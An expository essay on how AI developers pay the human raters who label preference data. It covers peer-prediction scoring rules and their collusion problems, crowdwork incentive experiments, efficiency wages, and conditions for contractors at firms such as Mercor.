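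A test question can have a definite answer that takes time to find. For example, a developer could take a long, accurate response, change one figure in a copy of it, and ask which version is better. Raters who check both versions will find the error, but a glance at the layout won't reveal it. Writing such questions takes longer than having a reward model pick the most obvious pairs. They also test only whether raters notice errors, and a rater who is good at that may still rush judgements of tone or usefulness that have no right answer.

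## Paying raters for agreeing with each other

A developer can write test questions only for items whose answers it already knows, which excludes close calls and matters of taste. For those, it can give the same item to several raters and base their pay on how their labels compare. Researchers call this peer prediction. Such payment rules are hard to design because raters can agree without reading the items.

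### Why paying for matches fails

The simplest rule pays two raters whenever their labels match. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains a factual error, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time match when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so 68% of the time. A rater who guesses matches a careful one 50% of the time. Care therefore raises a rater's chance of matching a careful partner by 18 percentage points, but two raters who answer "yes" to everything match every time.

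When one answer is much more common, a rater can match others more often without colluding, by always giving that answer. Suppose 90% of the items contain no error. A careful rater with 80% accuracy then answers "no error" 74% of the time. A second rater with the same accuracy would match the first 68% of the time by reading carefully and 74% of the time by always answering "no error".

### Subtracting the agreement that comes free

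*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a rule that removes the reward for blind agreement. In its simplest form, it uses three items. Both raters label the first item, only the first rater labels the second, and only the second rater labels the third. Each rater gains a point if their labels on the first item match, and loses a point if the first rater's label on the second item matches the second rater's label on the third. The second and third items are unrelated, so matches between their labels reflect only how often the raters would agree without looking at the items. The raters don't know which items serve which purpose.

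Two careful raters score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two raters who always answer "yes" score 1 − 1 = 0, and a rater who flips a coin scores 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. If care costs a rater 5 cents an item, a point must be worth at least 5/0.18, or about 28 cents, to cover it. On the lopsided items, always answering "no error" also scores zero, but careful raters score only 0.06 because they often agree by chance, so a point must be worth about 77 cents.

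Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful work and honest reporting form an equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by being the only one to act differently. No other equilibrium pays raters more. Their proof allows raters to differ in skill, as long as careful work is never worse than guessing.

A careful rater still scores −1 on about 16% of items, so the developer has to add up scores over a batch to avoid fining anyone. Over 100 independently scored items, a careful rater's total falls below zero less than 1% of the time. But a guesser's total is above zero about half the time, and if pay can't go below zero, the guesser is paid for those batches and loses nothing on the others. The developer then has to raise the value of a point from 28 to about 33 cents to make careful work worthwhile.

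A bigger weakness is that each rater's reward for care depends on how careful the others are. If the others read only half of their items, care adds 0.09 points instead of 0.18. At 28 cents a point, that is 2.5 cents for 5 cents' worth of effort. If nobody else reads at all, care earns nothing. Liu and Chen (2017) note in *Sequential Peer Prediction* that everyone guessing can therefore be an equilibrium too. Raters earn less this way than if everyone worked carefully, but no rater can do better by being the only one to take care.

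In theory, a few trusted raters solve this problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if each item has any chance of going to a rater who is sure to be honest and more accurate than a coin flip, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium. But the pay still has to make up for the extra effort. If one partner in a hundred is trusted and the rest guess, careful work earns a rater 0.0018 more points per item, so a point would have to be worth about $28 before the first rater had reason to start reading the items.

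A developer seldom knows how accurate its raters are or what care costs them. Liu and Chen's method tries out different bonus levels and estimates accuracy from the share of labels that match, m:

accuracy = 1/2 + √(2m − 1)/2

The formula correctly converts a match rate of 68% into an accuracy of 80%. But if raters all used the same shortcut, they would always match, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100%. The method divides raters into two groups so that they aren't tempted to answer badly at low bonuses to make the developer think it has to pay more.

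Preference labels give weaker incentives than factual questions. On the close calls from the earlier expert-check example (c̄ = 0.2), two careful raters would match 60% of the time, so their score would be only 0.10 and a point would have to be worth 50 cents.

### When there are more than two answers

Some developers also ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose raters choose among four labels and use each a quarter of the time. The table shows how often a second careful rater gives each label after the first has favoured answer A. The figures for answer B mirror these.

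| First rater's label | Second: A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 48% | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| A slightly better | 36% | 32% | 20% | 12% |

If only identical labels count as a match, honest raters match 40% of the time and would match 25% of the time by chance, so they score 0.15. If they all exaggerate by replacing "slightly" with "much", they match 76% of the time and would match 50% of the time by chance, so they score 0.26 and earn more.

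Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fixed this with a rule they call Correlated Agreement. For each pair of labels i and j, the developer calculates

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

Δ is the chance that two raters give labels i and j to the same item, minus the chance of that combination on unrelated items. If Δ is positive, the combination counts as a match, even if the labels differ. In the example, "much better" and "slightly better" for the same answer count as a match, so honest raters now score 0.26 as well.

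Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the content scores zero. But another strategy may pay just as much as honesty. In the example, raters who exaggerate also score 0.26, so the rule gives them no reason to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

The problem is common on graded scales. Shnayder and colleagues looked at 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. A developer that doesn't know which labels tend to occur together can estimate this from half of the items and use the estimate to score the other half.

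### Using a third answer

These rules assume that the items are interchangeable, like separate draws from the same pile. Comparisons that share answers are not interchangeable, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this pattern in a rule designed for comparisons.

Suppose there is a third answer about the wool jumper, C, which is correct but long-winded. Among careful raters, 90% prefer A to B, 80% prefer C to B, and 31% prefer C to A. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Two raters match if they both choose the first-named answer in their pairs or both choose the second-named one. The first rater gains a point for matching the second rater and loses a point for matching the third.

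If the first rater picks A, they match the second rater 80% of the time and the third 31% of the time, so they average 0.49 points. Picking B averages −0.49 points, and flipping a coin averages zero. The rule works because someone who finds A better than B should expect others to find C more impressive beside B than beside A.

Chen, Feng and Yu proved that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and that no equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Their assumptions cover the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, but the developer may need up to six times as many comparisons to complete the sets of three. The researchers tested the rule on existing data about people's sushi preferences. Although the data fit the assumptions imperfectly, honest reporting still had the stronger incentive.

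Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address RLHF more directly. Their principal-agent model lets raters choose both how much effort to make and whether to report honestly, and its assumptions match those of reward modelling. They argue that a good payment scheme should have three properties:

- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which concerns ruling out equilibria where raters answer without information.
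- ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, a version of the usual requirement that honesty be a rater's best response to honest colleagues.
- Effort Competitiveness, which concerns the effort the scheme gets from raters.

They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. This is a research proposal, and they have not yet proved the claim or tested the scheme on raters.

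### Raters who care about more than the average

Most of these guarantees concern a rater's average score. That is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score and raters don't mind risk. But Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the guarantees can fail when raters are risk-averse or the developer pays a bonus only above a cutoff.

Suppose two raters answer the same two yes-or-no questions, and the developer uses each question once to reward agreement and once to measure chance agreement. A rater gets the highest possible score only by matching the other rater on both questions and answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If only that score earns the bonus, guessing pays better than careful work, because a careful rater with 80% accuracy gets it 23% of the time, while a rater who answers one "yes" and one "no" without reading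 gets it 25% of the time.

The developer can remove this problem with a lottery that converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers more money to less then wants the highest average score, whatever their attitude to risk. But if pay has a floor, the lottery can be very expensive. On a scale from −1 to 1, a careful rater's average score of 0.18 becomes a 59% chance of winning, while a guesser has a 50% chance. If a batch of 100 items takes $5 worth of effort, the prize would have to be about $56 to make careful work worthwhile, and a careful rater would earn almost $33 on average.

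Zhang and colleagues reduce the role of luck by dividing the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each. They also propose enforced agreement, a rule for two-answer questions in which the developer decides in advance how many of each answer a rater's batch should contain. If the target is 50 of each and a rater answers "yes" 70 times out of 100, the developer flips 20 of those answers at random before counting matches, so raters gain nothing by overusing the common answer. In most of their simulations, this rule detected differences in effort better than other rules with the same guarantee. It would suit preference pairs fairly well, because shuffling the two responses between left and right makes an even split the natural target.

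Rankings allow a simpler solution. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), raters rank several items, and the developer pays them according to how many pairs they and another rater put in the same order. Four items make six pairs, so raters whose rankings differ only in the order of the top two agree on five. The rule doesn't subtract chance agreement. If nothing distinguishes the items in advance, a rater who finds one better than another should expect a colleague to be more likely to agree than disagree.

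The researchers proved that, if the other raters are honest, an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other ranking, so the result holds for risk-averse raters too. It also holds for raters who know more than they report, such as a preference rater who has to record both a clear win and a narrow one as a 1. But the claim that honesty pays better than collusion requires that raters can't coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. If everyone ranked the answers in the order they appeared on the screen, they would agree perfectly, so the developer has to shuffle them, though raters could still coordinate by ranking answers by length.

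### Duplicating work as a form of supervision

Giving an item to two raters costs more than giving it to one, so a developer also has to decide how often to duplicate the work. In *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, Bohren and Kravitz (2016) treat duplication purely as a way to monitor workers. In their example, a website hires people to flag images that break its rules, and 95% of the images are acceptable. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents of effort and always reveals the right answer.

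If the site could fine workers, it could duplicate very few images and set a large penalty for a mismatch. With one image in ten duplicated, the penalty would be $3.98. The average cost approaches 2 cents an image as duplication becomes rarer.

Without fines, the site can pay only when it has duplicated an image and the two answers match. It has to pay about 19 times as much for a match on a flagged image as for one on an acceptable image, since otherwise workers would call everything acceptable. The average cost is about 4 cents an image. In an earlier version of the work, *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013), each worker needed at least 40 cents for a single image, because the wage was the same for either answer and looking improved a worker's chance of being right only from 95% to 100%. Paying more for matches on the rarer, flagged images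 accounts for much of the saving.

The site can save more by giving each worker ten images and paying only if all the duplicated answers match. Someone who skips an image then risks losing the pay for all ten, and the cost falls almost to 2 cents an image.

This contract depends on workers trusting the site to say when it has duplicated their images, since the site could avoid paying by hiding a duplicate. Bohren and Kravitz solve this by paying workers unless a duplicate shows a mismatch, but the site then has to duplicate more images, which raises the cost for a single image to about 10 cents. Vendors would face the same problem with raters, who usually can't see what their colleagues answered.

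All-or-nothing pay also suits tasks with obvious answers much better than preference labels. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time will match on ten items in a row only 2% of the time. If care costs a rater 5 cents an item, a prize of about $25 for a full match would make it worthwhile, and the developer would pay only about 52 cents a batch on average. But careful raters would receive nothing for 98% of their batches, and few people could live on such irregular pay.

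In Bohren and Kravitz's model, a second label is useful only for monitoring the first. But careful people disagree about preferences, so a second preference label also helps the developer estimate how many people prefer each answer. Duplicating preference labels therefore wastes less money than the model implies.

### When everyone picks the longer answer

Agreement pay can reward raters for relying on an obvious cue that they all share. Suppose raters ignore the content and pick the longer of two answers, and the developer shuffles which answer appears first. They match on every shared pair and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the honest raters in the first example. At 28 cents a point, the shortcut earns 14 cents an item for no effort, while careful work earns 5 cents and costs the rater 5 cents in effort.

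Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that for every payment rule that uses only raters' reports, without advance knowledge of how careful judgements are distributed, there are situations where all raters do better by ignoring the content. A cue that takes no effort to read could produce exactly the same pattern of labels as careful judgement. The rule would then have to pay the same for both, so raters would be better off using the cue.

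The problem can be worse in practice, because careful raters disagree and a visible cue gives everyone the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this and say their rule is safe when honest judgements earn more than judgements based on any other feature of the items could. On evenly balanced pairs, the highest possible score is 0.50, and raters can reach it only if they never disagree, which is easy when they all judge by length.

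Using a third answer doesn't help. Ranking by length is perfectly consistent, so if every rater does it, the *Carrot and Stick* rule pays them as much as it would pay honest raters who never disagreed. Real honest raters do disagree, so they would earn less than raters who all rank by length.

This can happen without raters conspiring. Suppose the developer doubles the value of a point to 56 cents and length is unrelated to quality. Careful work is the better choice only while fewer than about 13% of the other raters pick the longer answer. Beyond that, each rater earns more by joining them. Once the habit is common, the formula rewards the same kind of shared error that does lasting damage to a reward model.

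### Adding a few items with trusted answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose having a trusted evaluator judge a random sample of items, so that raters can no longer count on a shortcut that their colleagues use but the evaluator doesn't. They find, surprisingly, that a developer with such checks may do better to drop agreement pay entirely and pay a fixed amount for unchecked items.

Suppose the developer checks some items against the answers of a trusted evaluator, who replaces the second rater and is also right 80% of the time. Each checked item pays by the Dasgupta-Ghosh formula at $1 a point. A careful rater earns an average of 18 cents per checked item, while one who goes by length averages nothing. To cover 5 cents of effort per item, the developer has to check 28% of the items.

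If the unchecked items pay for agreement between raters at the same $1 a point, the shortcut becomes attractive again, because raters who all pick the longer answer would earn 50 cents on each of those items. The developer would have to check 74% of the items to make honest work pay at least as well. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that, under fairly mild conditions, adding agreement pay never reduces the number of checks needed for any rule they knew of that met their definition.

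Fixed pay for unchecked items also means that each rater's earnings don't depend on the other raters, so careful work is worthwhile whatever the others do. The researchers had already used a similar system for students grading one another's work, and found that it worked well over three years of a large course.

Their theorem counts only the checks and treats the payments as free, which makes sense for course grades but not for wages. A developer can usually pay more per check and make fewer of them. In the example, checking about 6% of the items would be enough at $5 a point, and a risk-neutral rater's average pay would stay the same. Like hidden test questions, the checked items need to include many where the shorter answer is better.

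Bohren and Kravitz reach the opposite conclusion, that under a broad range of conditions, comparing workers with one another works better than inserting images with known answers. But they assume that workers either look at an image and learn the truth or learn nothing. This leaves out any cue that everyone can see with little effort, so the main objection to paying for agreement doesn't arise. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's assumptions seem much more realistic for a long chatbot answer, because raters can see its length and layout at once.

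The two approaches can be combined. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Trusted graders check the top layer, and the scheme compares each lower layer with the one above. Students in the second layer know that those above them have good reason to be careful, so they do best by being careful too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below. The scheme works only if everyone knows which layer they are in.

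### What honest raters with unusual tastes lose

Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that each item has a true answer, though nobody can check it. A careful rater is then more likely than not to be right, and so to agree with other careful raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that honest reporting is harder to reward when there is no true answer, because some people will be in the minority however carefully they read.

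Suppose 80% of raters prefer brief answers, 20% prefer detailed ones, and every comparison pairs a brief answer with a detailed one, in shuffled order. An honest rater who prefers brief answers matches a randomly chosen colleague 80% of the time and scores 0.30, while an equally honest rater who prefers detailed ones matches 20% of the time and scores −0.30. The second rater would earn more by flipping a coin than by reading carefully, and would earn the most by guessing what most people prefer.

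If the minority starts guessing what the majority will choose, the developer's data will show that all raters, rather than 80%, prefer brief answers. The score gap between the two styles then has no upper limit, and the reward model learns nothing about the minority's preference.

Some rules pay more for matching on an uncommon answer. The rule in *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) divides the payment for a match by the square root of how often raters agree on that answer. If two raters agree on "yes" for 64% of items and on "no" for 4%, a match on "no" pays four times as much as a match on "yes". This encourages a rater to report a rare fault that others would probably notice too. It doesn't help the rater who likes detail, because after shuffling, that rater's labels are "first" and "second", like everyone else's, and neither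 is rare.

A developer could limit the harm by comparing raters only with others who have similar tastes. But it would first need to know those tastes, and it would have trouble telling raters who share a taste from raters who take the same shortcut. The developer could also pay for agreement only on factual questions, where disagreement is better evidence of a mistake.

### Whether people would play along

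The theorems describe equilibria, but experiments have had mixed results on whether people reach the honest equilibrium. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list three studies in which people answered truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that a study that found no such problem offered people many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on the same one. Preference labels have only two possible answers, although shuffling the order of the responses at least prevents raters from profiting by always choosing the one on the left.

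Raters might also find the honest equilibrium by trial and error. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that under Correlated Agreement with two possible answers, people who follow certain learning rules based on past rewards eventually report truthfully. The proof covers how they report what they have seen, but not whether they would also learn to put in effort or would find a profitable shortcut first.

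None of this research reports an AI developer paying raters by a peer-prediction formula. Several of the papers mention RLHF as a motivation, but their tests use simulations or existing data. Developers and vendors publish little about how they pay raters, so one may be using such a formula without disclosing it. None of the raters at Mercor described earning more for agreeing with a colleague.

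## Does higher pay buy better work?

In Holmström's model, raising pay does not by itself make a rater more careful. The risk-neutral rater in the earlier example takes care because a passed audit pays $25 more than a failed one. If the developer adds $5 to both payments, the gap is still $25, so the rater has no new reason to take care.

Under this model, pay should improve work only if it depends on the work's quality. Researchers have tested this on crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small payments, often through the Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace. The results look contradictory at first, partly because the tasks differed and partly because workers made their own assumptions about what would get them paid.

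### Higher rates brought in more work

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people different rates to put shuffled traffic-camera photographs, taken two seconds apart, back in order. When the pay rose from 1 cent a task to 10 cents, people did more tasks but were no more accurate. In a second experiment, people did more when they were paid than when they weren't, but the amount of pay affected neither how much they did nor how well they did it.

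Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. But paying by quota, where workers are paid for completing a set amount of work, got better work for less money than an equivalent rate per piece.

According to The Penn Gazette's report on a lecture by Watts, people who were already doing the job badly responded to extra money by handing in more mediocre work. That could be a problem for a developer that pays per label. Suppose two raters supply 1,000 labels each, one at a care level of 0.9 and the other at 0.5. If higher pay per label leads the careless rater to supply 2,000 while the other still supplies 1,000, average care falls from 0.70 to 0.63. Under the earlier rule that a label's worth grows with the square of care, the developer gets 50% more labels but only 23% more value,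 and pays more for each label.

### A dollar for finding typos

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, varied how much workers were paid separately from whether their pay depended on quality. They offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers heard nothing more about pay. Others were told they would get an extra $1 for handing in the work, and a third group was told they would get the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found.

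Each offer led workers to find an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers paid only 50 cents. Because only about half of the workers earned the quality bonus, it cost 36 cents per additional mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional dollar. Both effects are only just statistically significant by the usual test.

The simple model doesn't explain why an unconditional extra dollar improved the work. But someone who posts a task on Mechanical Turk can reject the result, and the worker then earns nothing and gets a lower approval rating. To test whether fear of rejection mattered, the researchers told half of the workers that they would certainly get their base pay if they found at least one mistake, which took almost no effort. Among workers without a bonus, the guarantee lowered the number of mistakes found by 1.5, about as much as the extra dollar had raised it.

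Ho and colleagues therefore add the worker's beliefs to the principal-agent model. A worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

U(q) = p · P(base | q) + b · P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing work of quality q. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses, which may be far from the truth.

Suppose a worker thinks that more care would raise the chance of acceptance from 85% to 95%, but would need at least 10 cents in extra expected pay to make the effort. At a base pay of 50 cents, the extra care adds only 5 cents, so the worker doesn't bother. At $1.50 it adds 15 cents and is worthwhile. If payment is certain, extra care adds nothing to expected pay at either rate.

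A fixed fee can therefore work like a quality bonus if raters believe they will lose the fee for poor work. This gives a developer an uncomfortable reason to leave raters unsure whether they will be paid, and disputes over unpaid work at Scale AI show the problems that uncertainty can cause. A clear target may serve the same purpose as the uncertainty. Among workers who could earn the bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes, guaranteeing payment made no detectable difference.

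### The size of the bonus and the pass mark

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen financial and social incentives for a content-analysis task, in which people answer set questions about material they have looked at. Most made little difference to quality. Of the four that tied pay to performance, only one produced detectably better work than no incentive. It penalized workers whose answers disagreed with other people's, which crudely resembles peer prediction. With so many comparisons, this one success could be luck.

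The bonus was just 3 cents on top of 30 cents. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) tested bonuses that were much larger relative to base pay, from 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent. The size of the bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort.

Ho and colleagues' proofreading task helps explain both results. They offered 451 workers either no bonus or a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 on top of the 50-cent base pay. The 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Across the whole range, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar, but the gains shrank once the bonus was fairly large. Shaw and colleagues' bonus may have been too small to be worth the effort, while Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was already four times the base pay. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, so their experiment can't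 show whether bonuses helped.

Changes in pay may matter more than its level. When Yin and colleagues gave people two similar tasks in a row, work improved if the second bonus was larger than the first and got worse if it was smaller.

The pass mark for a bonus can vary a good deal without much harm. In another round of proofreading, with 585 workers, those offered a bonus for finding 25% of the mistakes others had found caught 1.1 more mistakes than workers offered no bonus, and those with a 75% mark caught 1.2 more. The evidence for the 25% mark was weaker. A 100% mark had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

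How the researchers described the pass mark also mattered. The article had 20 mistakes, so 25% of those found by other workers was at most five. Yet workers who had to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those who had to find 25%, and slightly fewer than workers with no bonus. Workers didn't know how many mistakes there were, so those given a percentage may have aimed higher to be safe. In the earlier model, raters who can see the pass mark lower their effort towards it. In this experiment, a vaguer mark seems to have kept them working, although it could also discourage raters who think the bonus is out of reach.

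### Work that more effort can't improve

Ho and colleagues next invited 800 workers to look at 20 pairs of images and say which pairs were identical. They set each worker's pay at random and showed each worker only one offer, so better workers couldn't choose the better-paid version. Workers paid $1.50 did better than workers paid 50 cents. Workers paid 50 cents plus $1 for getting 80% of the pairs right did better still. A surprise bonus of $1 worked no better than the same money announced in advance, so gratitude probably doesn't explain why higher pay helped.

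On two other tasks, the quality bonus hardly changed anything.

| Task | Workers | Does more time go with better work? | Effect of a $1 quality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing images | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | Clear improvement |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear link | No clear effect |
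| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear link | No clear effect |

Without a bonus, workers already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They had more room with the spoken words, of which they got only 75.4% right. But listening harder may not help someone who can't make out a word through a strong accent, so the requester probably needed different workers for that task.

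Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if trying harder produces better work. They suggest that a requester first run a small pilot at fixed pay and check whether people who spend longer do better. The test is cheap but rough, because people who take longer may also be more skilled or more conscientious. Beck and colleagues' task with emissions tables would probably fail it, since total time had almost no correlation with accuracy.

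The distinction also fits earlier research outside crowdwork. A 1999 review of 74 papers by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found that pay for performance improved average results on tasks where effort helps, such as memory, clerical work and problem-solving.

The limited benefit of extra effort may also explain Mason and Watts's result, since Watts described the photographs as hard to sort when traffic was moving slowly. Ho and colleagues suggest instead that instructions or a tutorial had already shown workers what acceptable work looked like, so a higher rate gave them no reason to worry more about rejection.

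None of these tasks involved preference labels. Liu and colleagues' Prolific experiment did, but it offered all 90 raters the same bonus, so it could not compare bonus sizes. Preference work probably includes all these kinds of task. Finding a changed figure in a long answer is much like proofreading, while judging a legal argument without legal training is more like transcribing an unfamiliar accent. A developer that offers one bonus for both may get more careful fact-checking but no better legal judgement.

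Time limits can also stop extra effort from helping. The reviewers whom Wen and colleagues paid for correct verdicts already used their full three minutes per passage, so a larger bonus couldn't have given them more time. The same applies to raters on low hourly pay with strict time targets, such as those at Google's contractors.

### When a small payment is worse than none

A very small bonus may do more harm than no bonus. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test, mostly on reasoning and computation. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for taking part. The researchers split the students into four equal groups and paid each group a different amount per correct answer.

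| Pay per correct answer | Average score | Students scoring below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that mentioning money changes what people think they are doing. Students who hear nothing about payment for answers may try because they have agreed to take a test. Students offered 3 cents an answer compare the money with the effort and decide it is too little.

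They found a similar pattern among pairs of high-school students who collected donations door to door. Unpaid pairs raised 239 shekels on average, those paid a 1% commission raised 154, and those paid 10% raised 219.

In both experiments, the drop from no payment to a small one is statistically weak. In the test, much of the drop came from students who barely tried. Without the scores below 16, the averages were 33.1 for no pay and 30.7 for 3 cents, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a later, similar experiment, participants averaged about 18 correct answers whether they got a euro, a cent or nothing for each one.

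People who set the pay don't seem to expect the drop. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a partner gave, and could give the partner a tenth of it. 87% chose to pay. Judging by the averages in the table, paying cut their expected earnings from 28.4 shekels to about 20.8.

Raters already work for money, so the comparison with unpaid students applies only loosely. But a bonus of a few cents might suggest to a conscientious rater that the developer doesn't value careful work much.

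### Good pay as something to lose

The crowdworkers in these experiments could lose one payment and a little reputation, but a rater with steady work can lose all future pay from the job. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this idea in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984) to explain why employers may pay more than they need to fill a job. An employer that dismisses anyone it catches shirking can encourage care by paying this higher wage, known as an efficiency wage, because dismissed workers lose it.

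Suppose a rater works in batches, doing a batch carefully takes extra effort that the rater values at $5, and the rater's next-best use of that time is worth $10. A wage of $15 a batch would be just enough for the rater to accept careful work. But a rater doing careful work at that wage would be no worse off after losing the job, so the threat of dismissal wouldn't motivate them. For the threat to work, the developer has to pay more than $15.

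If the developer catches a careless batch 10% of the time, and the job would otherwise last T more batches on average, dismissal costs the rater T times the premium. Skipping care saves $5 and carries a 10% risk of that loss. The lowest wage that makes care worthwhile is therefore

wage = 10 + 5 + 5/(0.1 × T)

The wage needed to prevent careless work is $16 when the rater has 50 more batches to come, but $40 when only two remain, because the rater then has little future work to lose. Better checks can lower that wage. If the developer caught half of all careless batches, $20 would be enough for the two-batch job.

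The formula assumes that the job is equally likely to end after any batch, so the rater cannot predict when it will end. If a rater on $16 knew that the work would stop after exactly 50 batches, they would do best to take care on the first 32 and skim the last 18, because by then they would have too little left to lose. Ending a project without notice therefore avoids a drop in care during its last days, but raters come to expect every project to be short, which weakens the incentive to take care.

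A vendor could tell raters in advance when a job will end and still encourage care by holding back some of their pay until then. For a job that both sides know will last two batches, $65 on completion ($32.50 a batch) would be enough if the vendor paid it only to raters it hadn't caught being careless. But raters would need to trust the vendor to pay them fairly if it cancelled the project halfway.

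Shapiro and Stiglitz also showed why efficiency wages depend on jobs being hard to find. If every employer pays a premium and a dismissed worker can start a similar job the next day, the worker loses nothing by being dismissed. In their model, employers keep raising wages until some people are unemployed, and the risk of joining them keeps the others from shirking.

### What raters at Mercor stand to lose

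Advertised rates for expert raters in late 2026 seem high enough that raters would want to keep the work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

More typical offers are lower and vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects advertised rates from vendors' public job boards. AITraining.jobs is also a job board, so it has an interest in making the work look attractive. For jobs open to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026, the rate card lists a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Mercor's median for red-teaming was $50 and AfterQuery's was $150. In law, medicine and finance, vendors'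 medians ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

It is hard to estimate income from an hourly rate if the hours are uncertain. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. That is less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Contractors have no set hours, so their earnings vary widely. Fortune (2026) reports that some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

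If a batch in the example took a day, a project lasting three months, or about 60 working days, would need a premium of 83 cents a day. A project with two days left would need $25 a day. Mercor seems to have both long and short projects, and raters often can't tell which kind they have joined.

According to the feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza that 凤凰网 translated, the contractor whose first project stopped after two days was a copywriter saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor then offered her another job, and the induction call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. She worked until she had to sleep. Managers on that project announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A screenwriter waited five weeks for a project that managers kept promising was about to begin.

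In another passage from Dzieza's feature, quoted in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), workers asked how long a batch of evening tasks would last. One wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not", and nobody answered. A screenwriter in the same feature, quoted by Longreads, called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme".

A rater may keep working for the same vendor after a project ends. The copywriter got a second contract within days and later a third, so she stood to lose her place at Mercor as well as the current project. A vendor could strengthen this incentive by offering new work first to raters whose earlier labels had passed its checks. Careless raters would then risk losing future projects too, and the vendor wouldn't have to raise wages. But raters would have to see that careful work leads to more work, which is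 hard to believe when they hear nothing for months between jobs.

Many of these raters also have poor alternatives, which makes even irregular work valuable to them. Handshake, an early-career job site that also places people in AI training jobs, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. One of the writers in 凤凰网's account had no other income. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's terms, a weak job market helps discipline workers, so the vendor can pay a smaller premium.

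Falling pay weakens the incentive to do good work, because a rater who expects the rate to drop has less to lose than the current rate suggests. The copywriter's third project resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less, and in the same time she also had to find requests that the model failed at. Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed described demands rising while time allowances and pay fell. If raters respond as people did in Yin and colleagues' experiment, the pay cut itself may also make their work worse.

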